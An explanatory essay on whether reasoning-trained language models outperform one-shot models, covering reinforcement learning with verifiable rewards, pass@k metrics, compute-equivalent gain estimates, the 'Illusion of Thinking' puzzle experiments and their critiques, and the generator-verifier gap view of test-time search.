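# Do reasoning models gain capability over one-shot language models, and what does the answer imply about test-time search?

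## How reasoning models work and how a gain is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model given extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long working text before it answers. In this text, called a reasoning trace, the model works through a problem in steps, tries possible answers and often drops one for another. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, scored far higher in competition mathematics than earlier models and made the idea popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training such models. By July 2026, Raschka (2026) described them in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* as a standard part of new releases.

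The natural comparison is with a one-shot model, a general language model that lacks the training that reasoning models get and answers in one go. (This is unrelated to "one-shot prompting", where the prompt contains one worked example.) Reasoning models beat one-shot models on many problems that take several steps. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they measure different things and call them all capability.

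### From the next token to the reasoning trace

Reasoning models and one-shot models produce text in the same way. The model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the pick is random, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

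Suppose a user asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(x + 6) = x. A model that answers directly must do nearly all the work in a single pass through the network. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that one pass is badly suited to search, because the network has a fixed number of layers, while a search must choose each step based on the last and continue until it reaches the goal, however long that takes. Writing steps down gets around this limit, because each new pass can read what earlier passes wrote. They cite a theorem that, in an idealised setting, a transformer (the usual design of these networks) can simulate any computation of t steps if it may write t intermediate tokens. The theorem shows only that some choice of weights could do this, and training may not find it.

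The simplest way to get a model to write out steps is to ask for them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt (eight, in their best-known experiment), and the models followed the same pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Prompting does not change the model's weights, and a prompted chain of thought tends to go directly from question to answer. On the equation above, it might square both sides to get x² − x − 6 = 0, factor that into (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, get x = 3 and x = −2, and answer 1.

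That answer is wrong. A reasoning model may well write the same lines, but its trace typically continues, and the sum 1 is a candidate answer that later text may keep or drop. Substituting x = 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which holds. Substituting x = −2 gives √4 = 2, which is not −2. Squaring introduced a false solution, so the model discards −2 and the final answer becomes 3. Here the model acted as the verifier, which is the general name for whatever judges a candidate answer. In other cases the verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker or a second model.

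Real traces contain passages much like this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which the model works on √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait" and returns to the original equation. Whether such turns cause the right answers or merely accompany them is a separate question.

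### Training on checked answers

Models usually learn to produce such traces through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, so nobody has to write example traces by hand. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, so it works only on tasks where such a check exists, chiefly mathematics and programming.

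*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the historical example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in detail. Its base model, the model before reasoning training, was DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human-written solutions. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags.

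Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 attempts at every one. A program then checked the attempts: in mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. A correct attempt earned a reward, and a second reward of equal weight went to attempts that kept to the format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scored each attempt against its own group:

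A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If we ignore the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each of those gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87, so a correct attempt has more influence on the update when correct attempts are rare. The update raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers that of the rest. A cap limits how much any single update can reward a change in those probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The process then repeats with the updated model.

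The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, not on the quality of the trace. But the update applies to the whole attempt, so whatever habits of working preceded correct answers also become more likely. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, each one's reward equals the group mean, and the question doesn't push the model towards a solution. RLVR can therefore reinforce a success only after the model has produced one by chance, although each round of training changes what the model may produce in the next. This is the source of a dispute over whether RLVR adds solutions or only performs sharpening, which means moving probability towards responses the base model already favours.

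DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning traces grew longer throughout training. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

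The size of that gain depends on the starting point. The 15.6% is the score of a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek also used more conventional methods to build a one-shot model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base, and it scored 39.2%. The gain is therefore 62 points over the base model and 39 over DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included a good deal of reasoning text and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. As a control, it applied a similar training method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. The method can therefore work without o1-style traces in the base model's data, though we can infer little from the control about how much such traces helped the larger model.

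DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model, went through a longer training process with example traces, further supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning. It scored 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero. The later stages mostly improved readability and general usefulness.

### Search inside a trace and search from outside

Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model on a task, as opposed to training it. Researchers often measure it in tokens. One way to use it is test-time search, which involves generating, judging and replacing candidate answers during the task.

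In the worked equation, the whole search took place inside one trace, and the model's own text determined what to check and when to stop. An outside program can run the search instead. It might sample 64 answers and return the most common one (majority voting), return the answer a verifier scores highest (best-of-N), or build a tree of partial solutions and choose which branches to extend. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search, a version of the last method, while developing R1. There were far more possible continuations than in a game like chess, and the network meant to tell good branches from bad was hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that such a search can help at answer time, but could not get the model to keep improving by training on the search results.

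Search can also be either serial or parallel. Serial search uses the budget on one long attempt that can build on itself, while parallel search divides it among many independent attempts. A trace is serial even when it tries several approaches, because later ones can make use of what went wrong in earlier ones. Outside programs can be parallel, as in majority voting, or serial, as when a program prompts the model to correct its last attempt. Systems commonly combine the two. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes one that runs up to 16 threads in parallel, with 16 rounds of verifying and refining in each. An outside program can also lengthen the search inside a trace. In budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes, the program suppresses the end marker when the model is about to stop thinking and can append the word "Wait".

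Papers use the term "internal" differently. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls both longer traces and repeated sampling "internal" because every token comes from the same weights and prompt. It uses "external" only for loops in which an instrument, such as a program that runs code, returns information the model did not have. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) applies "internal" only to models that adjust the length of their own reasoning.

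### pass@1, pass@k and three meanings of "more capable"

The basic score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Since attempts vary, evaluators estimate it from many: DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each AIME question and averaged. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

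pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 16 this comes to about 0.81, so a model that fails a problem nine times in ten will probably solve it at least once in sixteen tries. At p = 0.001, sixteen attempts give less than a 2% chance, and an even chance takes nearly 700. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same general point about parallel search, that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more search.

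The formula holds for a single problem, and applying it to a benchmark's average score can give a result that is far off. For example, a model might have a pass@1 of 0.1 on two benchmarks. If it solves every problem in the first a tenth of the time, its pass@16 there is 0.81, but if it always solves a tenth of the problems in the second and never solves the rest, its pass@16 there is still 0.1. Evaluators therefore calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed that putting an estimated p into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

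A model can have a high pass@k even if a user would often not get the right answer from it because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the measure amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance choose the best of the k attempts. Their code model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. When they chose one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%. Much of the difference between pass@1 and pass@k can be gained only with a good verifier. Reliability is a separate measure of how consistently a system succeeds on tasks it is able to solve. A model that is right 90% of the time has only about a 19% chance of being right sixteen times in a row.

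These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 benchmark problems with probability 0.05, and training turns it into a model that solves 70 of them with probability 0.8 and the other 30 never. Training raises pass@1 from 0.05 to 0.56 but lowers pass@100 from 0.99 to 0.70. Someone who will ask once and use the answer would reasonably call the trained model more capable, while someone who wants to know which problems a model can solve at all would look at pass@k for large k and conclude that training had made it less capable.

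A third meaning is a better score for the same number of tokens. On a set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-AI report that R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while OpenAI's one-shot model GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. R1 used about twelve times as many tokens, so a fair comparison should give GPT-4o more tries. Majority voting over 16 samples used more tokens in total than R1 and barely changed GPT-4o's score, so R1 stays well ahead of GPT-4o at equal length. The comparison cannot show that reasoning training is the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. Voting also finds a correct answer only when that answer is the most common one.

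Whether two methods have equal cost depends on the unit of measurement. Parallel attempts can use more tokens than a serial one and still finish sooner, and a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), earlier comparisons between a cheap model with extra computation and a stronger model answering once did not measure the cost in dollars or across domains. A model's name also no longer determines its cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes, and by Raschka's count each had five or six settings for reasoning effort.

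## How large the gain is, and where it disappears

OpenAI published the first large comparison of a reasoning model with a one-shot model in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives these pass@1 scores, in per cent, for o1-preview and for GPT-4o, its likely predecessor:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
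| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 89.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 |

MATH consists of competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU has exam questions on many subjects. The gain was 35 points on AIME and only 4 on MMLU. It also varied within GPQA Diamond, from 30 points in physics to 4 in biology. Majority voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only to 13.4%, so repeated sampling closed only a small part of the gap. Human evaluators preferred o1-preview's responses on data analysis, coding and mathematics. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o's for personal writing.

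Percentage points are an awkward unit for these gains. Gaining four points on a test that models have nearly mastered may be harder than gaining twenty on one they mostly fail, and we can't tell from points what else could have produced the same improvement.

### The gain in units of training compute

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. It measures how much more computation a one-shot model would have needed in pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, to match a reasoning model. This comparison is possible because models that use more computation in pre-training tend to score higher on benchmarks.

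The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Epoch plots their scores on a benchmark against their pre-training compute and fits an S-shaped curve f to the points. It then takes the reasoning model's score s, finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches s, and divides that by C, the compute used to train the one-shot counterpart:

gain = f⁻¹(s) / C

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training compute to match o1, while the reasoning training itself most likely added less than 20% to training compute.

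Epoch found similar values for Anthropic's Claude models. Its estimates range from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. Epoch could also roughly divide the gain for Claude, because users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", Anthropic's name for a long reasoning trace. It treated the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without extended thinking as the effect of reasoning training, and the further step from turning extended thinking on as the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2x from each.

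Epoch calls parts of its method "quite suspicious". The division assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the gain Epoch attributes to training comes from longer output. The fitted curve also ignores other improvements in pre-training methods, which could lead Epoch to underestimate the gain. Epoch had few models to fit the curve to, and benchmark questions may have leaked into training data. I think the gain is probably large on these benchmarks, but I would put little weight on the exact figure.

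The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch compared pairs of models across all its benchmarks, about 10% of the comparisons showed almost no improvement, while most of the others showed a rise of more than 5 points. Reasoning models had little advantage on GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Epoch suspects that developers find it harder to train models on tasks whose answers can't be clearly checked. That explanation is incomplete, because reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers. Tasks with checkable answers are also more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the 10% figure probably understates how often the gain disappears in ordinary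 use.

Epoch AI later measured the trend over time with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This difference does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI gives each model its highest score across effort settings, so the faster trend includes the effect of extra test-time compute. Developers have also probably put most of their other improvements into reasoning models.

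### How much repeated attempts recover

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how much a one-shot model can improve with repeated attempts. They tested four one-shot models and five reasoning models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes, spatial relations and two classic computer science problems, 3SAT and the travelling salesman problem (TSP). In 3SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. In TSP, it must find the shortest route through a set of points.

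Reasoning training helped on all eight benchmarks, but the improvement shrank as problems got harder. In calendar planning, the models wrote more as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, their token use levelled off at around the sixth difficulty level while accuracy fell quickly.

Balachandran and colleagues then measured pass@5 for the one-shot models, giving them five attempts and a perfect verifier. They compared the weakest model's result with the best average score of any model on a single attempt. The gap was only 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.5 on the spatial benchmark, but large on 3SAT, TSP and the two mathematics benchmarks. The small gap on GPQA means less than it seems to, because someone guessing at random among four options will hit the right one at least once in five tries 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and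 with a perfect verifier a lucky guess counts in full. Guessing helps far less when the answer is a whole route or an integer.

The team also let GPT-4o make up to 256 attempts in parallel, or up to 32 in sequence with feedback. Its accuracy on easy TSP problems rose from 42% to 95%, nearly the same as o1's, but it did not improve significantly on hard ones. So a one-shot model can already produce the right answer to some problems and lacks only a way to recognise it, while for other problems even hundreds of attempts contain hardly any right answers.

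### One model with reasoning off and on

Many recent models let users switch the reasoning trace off, so researchers can compare a model with itself instead of finding a matching pair. However, this comparison measures only what the trace adds. With the trace off, the model still isn't strictly a one-shot model, because it has had reasoning training and may write steps in its visible answer.

The comparisons from 2026 mostly agree that a trace helps on tasks that need extended reasoning and helps less on simpler ones. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier results in which models gain on algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but gain little or even lose on simple factual questions. It also cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which includes five matched pairs of thinking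 and non-thinking models, found the same split between extended reasoning and pattern matching. The benefit can also vary within one kind of task. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of sentiment labelling, thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset with many fine-grained emotions but gave mixed results on simpler labels.

On some tasks the trace takes extra time but barely changes the results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models imitate individual survey respondents. Thinking moved accuracy by at most 2 points, and each prediction took between 3 and 21 times as long. More surprisingly, *CT0* (2026) found little effect on cybersecurity tasks that take several steps. Running as an agent, alias3-max solved 97 of 171 subtasks with thinking and 96 without, while Mistral Large 4 solved 93 either way. Alias3-max completed 17 full challenges with thinking and 13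 without, but with one attempt per subtask that difference could easily be chance. An agent sees the results of its commands, so it can perhaps correct itself without a long trace.

Thinking can also lower scores. *CT0* aside, a small average change often hides large gains and losses. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking raised the average score of 12 models by 0.9 points. Scores rose 13.9 points on counting colours and fell 8.9 on judging volume, though with a default budget of only 1,024 tokens. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as controllers of agents that perceive and act in an environment. Thinking made both models better at perception and planning but worse at precise actions such as alignment. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, thinking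 made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and left Gemma4-31B about the same. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models won on one benchmark but lost every pairing on another.

Training affects how much a model gains from writing more. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Qwen3 gained about 5 points from thinking, and GPT-5 improved with each larger budget, though by less each time. Llama 3.1, which had no reasoning training and was only told to reason first, fell from 30.0% to 27.4%.

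A model with reasoning off can cost more to run than a different model with reasoning on. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran its Intelligence Index on several settings. GPT-5.5 at low effort scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning off, at half the cost (about $500 against $1,000). At medium effort, GPT-5.5 matched Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for a quarter of the cost. The choice of model can matter more than whether reasoning is on, at least when the models come from different developers.

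### Answers with no written reasoning at all

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt used a stricter baseline. He required the model to answer immediately with only a number, so it could not write out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition math problems, compared with 91% when it had 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved some problems that take a person several steps. One was to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Opus 4.5 got this right when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Such repetition raised its overall score from 45% to 51%, and so did meaningless filler, such as counting to 300. Earlier models did worse without written reasoning, with Claude Opus 4 solving 37% and the small Claude Haiku 3 about 10%. The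 baseline for measuring the gain from reasoning has therefore been rising.

Greenblatt's choice of problems matters because a model may have memorised the answers to well-known ones. Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of problems from past AIMEs and other well-known sets correctly with no written reasoning, and its success did not depend on how hard the problem was, which suggests memorisation. Switching reasoning on would appear to add very little on such a benchmark, however much it adds on new problems.

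### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Concern about memorised problems also motivated the best-known experiment on where the gain disappears, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They began by comparing reasoning models with their one-shot counterparts on mathematics tests, at equal token budgets. Pass@k was about equal on MATH-500, but the reasoning models led on AIME 2024 and by more on AIME 2025. The widening gap could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the one-shot models had seen more of the older tests. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so difficulty does not obviously explain the larger lead in 2025.

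The team therefore turned to four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
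- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, as Epoch AI points out.

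Shojaee and colleagues compared pass@k at equal total tokens, which gave the one-shot models more attempts, and found three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the one-shot models did as well or better, with fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, both kinds fell to zero at every token budget tested, though the reasoning models failed at a higher difficulty. The medium range is the strongest evidence here for a real gain, because the reasoning models did better even though pass@k favors the model with more attempts.

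In tests of five reasoning models, token use rose with puzzle size but began to fall near the collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of token budget left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's traces show that on easy puzzles it often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. It found the solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on hard ones.

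Two further results seemed to rule out the explanation that the models simply searched too little. When the prompt supplied the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The team suspects that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. It concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

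### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Within weeks, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models had reached their token limit, and that some of their outputs mentioned it. At its estimate of 10 tokens per move, a single full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version of their paper.

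But the collapse starts at seven or eight disks. The prompt told models to write the complete list of moves for every solution they explored, but an eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs about 2,550 tokens, so there was room for about 25 lists. The first error typically came at around move 40. Length can still matter in another way, because a small chance of error at each move ruins most long solutions. When Shojaee and colleagues had R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling. So random sampling did not cause the collapse, but a model can still make errors without it.

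The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat that holds k people can carry n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Apple's boat held three people in the larger puzzles, so six or more pairs could not cross. The original experiment still counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles. The revised version stops at five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models already fail at three pairs.

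*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also repeated the experiments. The Decoder reports that models reliably solved even large River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, but still failed on some moderately difficult ones. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is. The replication confirmed that models have trouble with Tower of Hanoi. It also found that token use varied with whether the model seemed to treat a puzzle as solvable, which suggests that falling effort may be a form of giving up. Giving up could be sensible or premature, depending on whether more work would have helped.

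The third reply concerned tools. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* asked models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution instead of a list of the moves. The models solved the 15-disk version, which has 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to using software in an exam on integration by hand. They have a point about what the test measures, but their own experiment showed that supplying the algorithm made no difference. Together, the two results suggest that, at least on Tower of Hanoi, the models knew the method but failed to carry it out move by move for long enough. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* makes the broader complaint that the Apple team passed over mundane explanations in favour of a grand one.

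These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the exact sizes at which they collapsed are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use the puzzles, though. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses several of them to test whether success on one kind of puzzle carries over to others, as it should if a model has learned a general method. *LEAD* (2026) focuses on execution. It puts the optimal strategy in the prompt and compares a model that is given its whole history with one that is given only the current position and makes a single move at a time.

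## The view that the gain comes from searching and checking

A model can solve Tower of Hanoi by following a known method. Many other problems have no such method, so the solver has to try candidate answers and reject the bad ones. One explanation of the gain is that reasoning models have learned to do this in their traces, while one-shot models commit to the first candidate they produce.

Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, explained the idea with two examples in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but a correct solution is easy to recognise. But someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think for two years and still get it wrong. Brown called the difference a "generator verifier gap" and placed all problems on a spectrum between the two examples.

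The full argument has four premises:

1. For many problems, it is easier to check a candidate answer than to find a correct one.
2. The model checks better than chance, which means that it accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones.
3. The model can use a failed check to choose its next attempt.
4. Training rewards the model for searching in this way.

### Is checking easier than finding?

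In a small Sudoku, every row, column and 2×2 block of a 4×4 grid must contain the digits 1 to 4. If the puzzle leaves 12 cells empty, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, ways to fill them. Checking one of these means looking at 12 groups of four digits. The difference between the work of searching and checking grows with the size of the grid, since no known method solves every large Sudoku quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which may take a team years to code, though anyone can quickly check whether it works.

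For facts, Brown's claim that checking is as hard as answering is too strong. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. GPT-5.4 showed the same gap on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score about 50% of the time, but when shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little training data, such as old lottery numbers.

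Davidson and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve GPT-5.4's recall of the basketball scores. It should have helped if easier checking were enough. A likely reason it didn't is that the model has to come up with the right score in its trace before it can recognise it, whereas the researchers supplied the candidates in the recognition test.

### Can the model do the checking?

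Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models check answers that they produced themselves. Their definition of the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is average accuracy. The score g gives an answer is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest. With these weights, the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the main experiments, f and g were the same model, which gave 128 answers to each question and checked each answer once.

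Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of 288 small Sudoku puzzles. Keeping only the grids that passed its own check raised the figure to 25.8%, so about three quarters of those grids were still wrong. If the puzzles were all equally hard, a correct grid would have been about 3.6 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing from checking, although the rules of Sudoku are simple. Song and colleagues suspect that pre-training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. A problem can therefore be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check.

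Qwen2-72B answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and the gap was below one percentage point at every model size. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding, because a model may well accept a wrong answer it has just produced, while a wrong score suggested by somebody else is easier to reject.

These were base models from 2024 or earlier. In mathematics, a model's check could remove a larger share of the remaining errors as pre-training compute rose, at least for some ways of checking, so current models can probably check more than these could.

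### What a failed check is worth

Suppose a model gets feedback only on completed Sudoku grids and starts again whenever one is wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.088, regardless of earlier failures, it needs about 11 attempts on average. A model that checks each entry as it goes can do much better. If it puts a 2 in the first of the 12 empty cells and finds another 2 in the same row, it can immediately rule out all 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) grids that start this way.

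A failed check on an obscure fact helps far less. Ruling out one basketball score leaves hundreds of others, with hardly any reason to prefer one of them. The model may remember something related that narrows the options, but then the gain comes from memory rather than from checking.

Hunter Lightman, another o1 researcher, said in the same interview that he had long waited to see a language model backtrack but doubted he would, since these models only predict the next token. He became convinced when a newly trained model beat OpenAI's earlier specialised systems on mathematics tests, and its traces included passages where it got stuck, wrote that its approach was wrong and reconsidered. As with DeepSeek's traces, this does not show whether the backtracking produced the score.

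### How training could reward checking

RLVR never rewards checking directly, but it can make checking more common. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and checks its work in eight. Four of those eight are correct, compared with two of the eight without a check. Under DeepSeek's formula, each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The attempts with a check average +0.26 and the others −0.26, so the update makes checking more likely. On a question about an obscure fact, where checking doesn't change the success rate, both averages would be about zero.

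Training can't reinforce checking that never occurs, so what a base model already does should affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 7 and 50 can make 57 with 50 + 7 × (3 − 2). Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama.

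The team then trained Llama on example traces that contained these habits before reinforcement learning. After this, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces with the right habits but wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, while traces of similar length filled with placeholder text did not help. So the habits seem to matter more than correct answers or extra length. However, Countdown is close to an ideal case for the search view, because a line of arithmetic can check a candidate. Also, two of the four habits are ways of planning rather than checking.

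The source of the verdict also matters. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had several small models learn from a shared answer without outside labels. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, while the gap shrank by 26% to 40%. A model that learns only from its own judgements seems to run out of things to learn from them. In RLVR, an outside program gives the verdicts and can reject answers that the model would have accepted.

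### The precedent from games

Part of the case for the search view comes from games, where programs have long benefited from searching during play. Brown worked on poker programs before joining OpenAI. In a TED talk hosted on VoiceTube, he describes a 2015 match in which his team's program lost to four top professionals. The program had played almost a trillion hands in training but spent only about 10 milliseconds on each decision, while its opponents sometimes thought for minutes. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, gives the margin as 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands.

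Brown then found that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. The chart of this effect in his lecture slides comes from a medium-sized poker game, so the exact factor may not apply to the game played in the match. The team rebuilt the program around search, and the new version, Libratus, beat four top professionals in 2017.

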